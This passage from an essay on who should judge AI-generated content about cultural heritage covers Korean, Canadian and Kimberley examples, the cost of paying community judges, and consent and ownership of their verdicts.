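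Johnson and colleagues suggest a less demanding first step, in which community members criticize a rubric that a model has drafted. Community members would have spotted the notetaker's screen within minutes. But omissions are harder to notice than mistakes, so it would be wise to ask people which features they consider most important before they see the draft.

For written answers, a panel could agree on criteria such as "names the area where people do this." The panel can't list every custom a model might invent, so people would still have to check new claims.

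### Who judges in Korea, Canada and the Kimberley

Some organizations already have arrangements for checking AI content about heritage, and they rely on quite different judges.

In South Korea, 76 young "Global AI Cultural Heritage Ambassadors" searched AI systems for errors about Korean culture between June 29 and July 26, 2026. A state research institute runs the scheme with the Voluntary Agency Network of Korea (VANK), a civic group that promotes Korea abroad. The Korea Times reported, in an article produced with the help of generative AI, that one system drew the fountain at Deoksu Palace as a traditional lotus pond like the one at Changdeok Palace.

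Young people can find errors like this because anyone can compare the picture with the real fountain. Seventy-six of them can also try far more prompts than a few historians could. The article doesn't report how many errors they found or whether any AI company corrected one. The scheme's sponsors have an interest in Korea's image. VANK is well known for campaigning over the name of the sea between Korea and Japan, so its ambassadors would be poor judges of an answer about that dispute. They would do better to report likely errors and leave disputed history to scholars from more than one country.

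CityNews' *‘Create change:’ Why these Indigenous entrepreneurs are leaning into AI* (2026) describes a tool that flags misinformation and racism about Indigenous peoples in written text. It was developed by wasikan kisewatisiwin ("kind electricity" in Cree), a Canadian company founded by the Métis entrepreneur Shani Gwin. Elders and community members helped build and train the model. Organizations can connect it to their own AI systems or use it as a writing aid, like a grammar checker.

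The elders therefore contribute their judgement during development, and the model applies it to texts they will never see. Gwin says the tool won't reveal traditional teachings. This limit is sensible because a writer can learn that a sentence is wrong without being told the teaching itself. But if the tool marked errors in an account of a secret rite, a user could work out the correct account by rewriting until the marks disappeared. For such subjects, the tool would have to flag the whole topic. The telecommunications company Telus has agreed to be the first tester, so there is little evidence yet of how well the tool works. Gwin says she will happily walk away if Indigenous communities don't like it.

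In the Kimberley region of Western Australia, the community has a say even earlier, in choosing which material the model may be given. *How AI has powerful uses for First Nations oral cultural knowledge* (Vaughan and Woolagoodja, 2026) describes work with archives about the Wororra people. Woolagoodja is a Traditional Owner whose grandfather, a Wororra lawman, spent decades working with linguists, anthropologists and filmmakers. The resulting records are now held in institutions far from the community.

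The team used Anthropic's Claude to read difficult handwriting in old field notebooks and to compare family trees from several sources. They then told it to answer only from published research, verified archives and records the community had approved. This saves people a great deal of judging because they approve a source once and the model can use it for many answers.

Approving a model's sources doesn't remove the need to check its answers. A model can misread a name in an approved notebook, and Vaughan and Woolagoodja warn that general-purpose AI mixes up sources and presents guesses as fact. They also note that genealogies determine who speaks for Country, meaning a people's ancestral land, so a wrong name in a family tree could deprive someone of that role. They report no error rate. The community-governed system they want, which would be closed to outside sources, is still in development.

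### What it would cost

Published pay differs a great deal between studies. The dollar equivalents of rupees are approximate.

| Study | Judges | Pay |
|---|---|---|
| Ayad and colleagues | Crowdworkers | $5 an hour in India, $7 in Nigeria, $13 in the US |
| *TALES* | Local readers in India | ₹1,000 for two hours, or about $6 an hour |
| Johnson and colleagues | Residents of Kerala and Tamil Nadu | ₹500 for two hours, or about $3 an hour |
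| Johnson and colleagues | Blind and low-vision people in the UK | £75 for 45 to 90 minutes |
| Lee and colleagues | Young adults familiar with both American and Chinese culture | $20 an hour |
| *ExpertQA* | Experts in many fields | $15 an hour, plus bonuses |
| *JudgmentBench* | Lawyers hired through a contractor | Usually $100 to $150 an hour |

These rates mostly reflect where people live and what they can charge in their profession. They are a poor measure of how rare the knowledge is, since the people who described the racing boat earned less per hour than a Nigerian crowdworker.

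Ochieng and colleagues don't state the value of their readers' vouchers, so this estimate assumes $20 an hour. At the *TALES* pace of 24 minutes per story, each reader would have spent about 24 hours on some 60 stories, plus eight hours in meetings. That comes to 608 hours for all 19 readers, so the study would have cost about $12,200, or $61 for each of its 199 stories.

Suppose a developer wants to check 100 answers about Igbo customs, with six claims in each. The crowdworker earns $7 an hour, and the scholar and two elders each earn $50 an hour, which is a guess. In the simple plan, the scholar and both elders read every answer at the *ExpertQA* pace. In the other plan, the crowdworker spends the same amount of time on each answer, splitting it into claims and checking the public facts. After repeated claims are merged, the scholar checks 60 claims at ten minutes each, and each elder checks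 120 at three minutes each. Both elders also read 20 of the corrected answers in full. Both plans include three hours of meetings per elder.

| | Everyone reads everything | Claims go to the right judge |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworker | None | 23 hours, $160 |
| Scholar | 23 hours, $1,150 | 10 hours, $500 |
| Two elders together | 52 hours, $2,600 | 27 hours, $1,360 |
| Total | $3,750 | $2,020 |

The time the elders spend judging falls by almost half, which matters more than the money saved because there are so few elders. The next batch should take even less time, since many of its claims will already have verdicts. A preference label can't be reused this way because it applies only to the two answers the rater compared.

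Paying staff could easily cost more than paying the judges. Two or three researchers attended each group discussion in the African study, and together the discussions took 60 to 90 hours of staff time before any analysis.

Paying the elders the crowdworker's $7 would save the developer about $1,170. Paying them as much as the lawyers would bring the elders' share to between $2,700 and $4,100. A large AI company can afford either, so cost is a poor reason to pay an elder less than a professor.

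### Consent, payment and ownership

Judges should know what the developer will do with their verdicts before they give any. *ExpertQA* set a good minimum by telling its experts that their work would help to evaluate language models and that the data would become public. An elder would also want to know whether the company will train a model on her answers, because she might agree to correct a model's mistakes but not to help train one. The consent form should ask about each use separately. If her community holds the knowledge collectively, she may also need its permission.

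Developers should pay judges by the hour, at the same rate whatever their verdicts. If "not ours to confirm" earned less than "true," the developer would be paying elders to disclose things. Paying per claim would reward quick guesses over calling a cousin who knows the answer.

Ownership is harder to arrange because researchers often publish their data. Lee and colleagues plan to release their dataset under an irrevocable Creative Commons licence that lets anyone reuse it with credit, even commercially. This is good for science and does little harm when the subject is convenience-store food. It would be much less suitable for a town's judgements about its own funerals, because the town could never withdraw them. Johnson and colleagues describe their workshops as "consultation," in which participants lacked the power to shape and own the results, and warn that this approach can become exploitative.

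It would be fairer for the community to keep the verdicts and license them to the developer for a stated purpose and period. The developer would still need its own record so that others could check its claim that a panel had approved an answer. That record could include the number of judges, their town and the date, but leave out what they said.

Participants in the rubric workshops could withdraw from the study at any time, but the rubrics now appear in an openly licensed paper, so nobody can recall the copies. Withdrawal is easiest when the developer uses verdicts only for testing, because it can delete an elder's verdicts and recalculate the score. Once the developer has trained a model on them, deleting the file doesn't remove what the model learned, and the only sure remedy is to retrain the model without those verdicts. The contract should therefore require the developer to log which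 models used which verdicts, and set a deadline for retiring or retraining a model after a withdrawal.

One elder may also withdraw when the others don't. The developer should then remove his words, but the custom belongs to the whole town, and he has no veto over what his neighbours say about it. The developer should note that the verdict now rests on two elders instead of three, and ask somebody else when it can.
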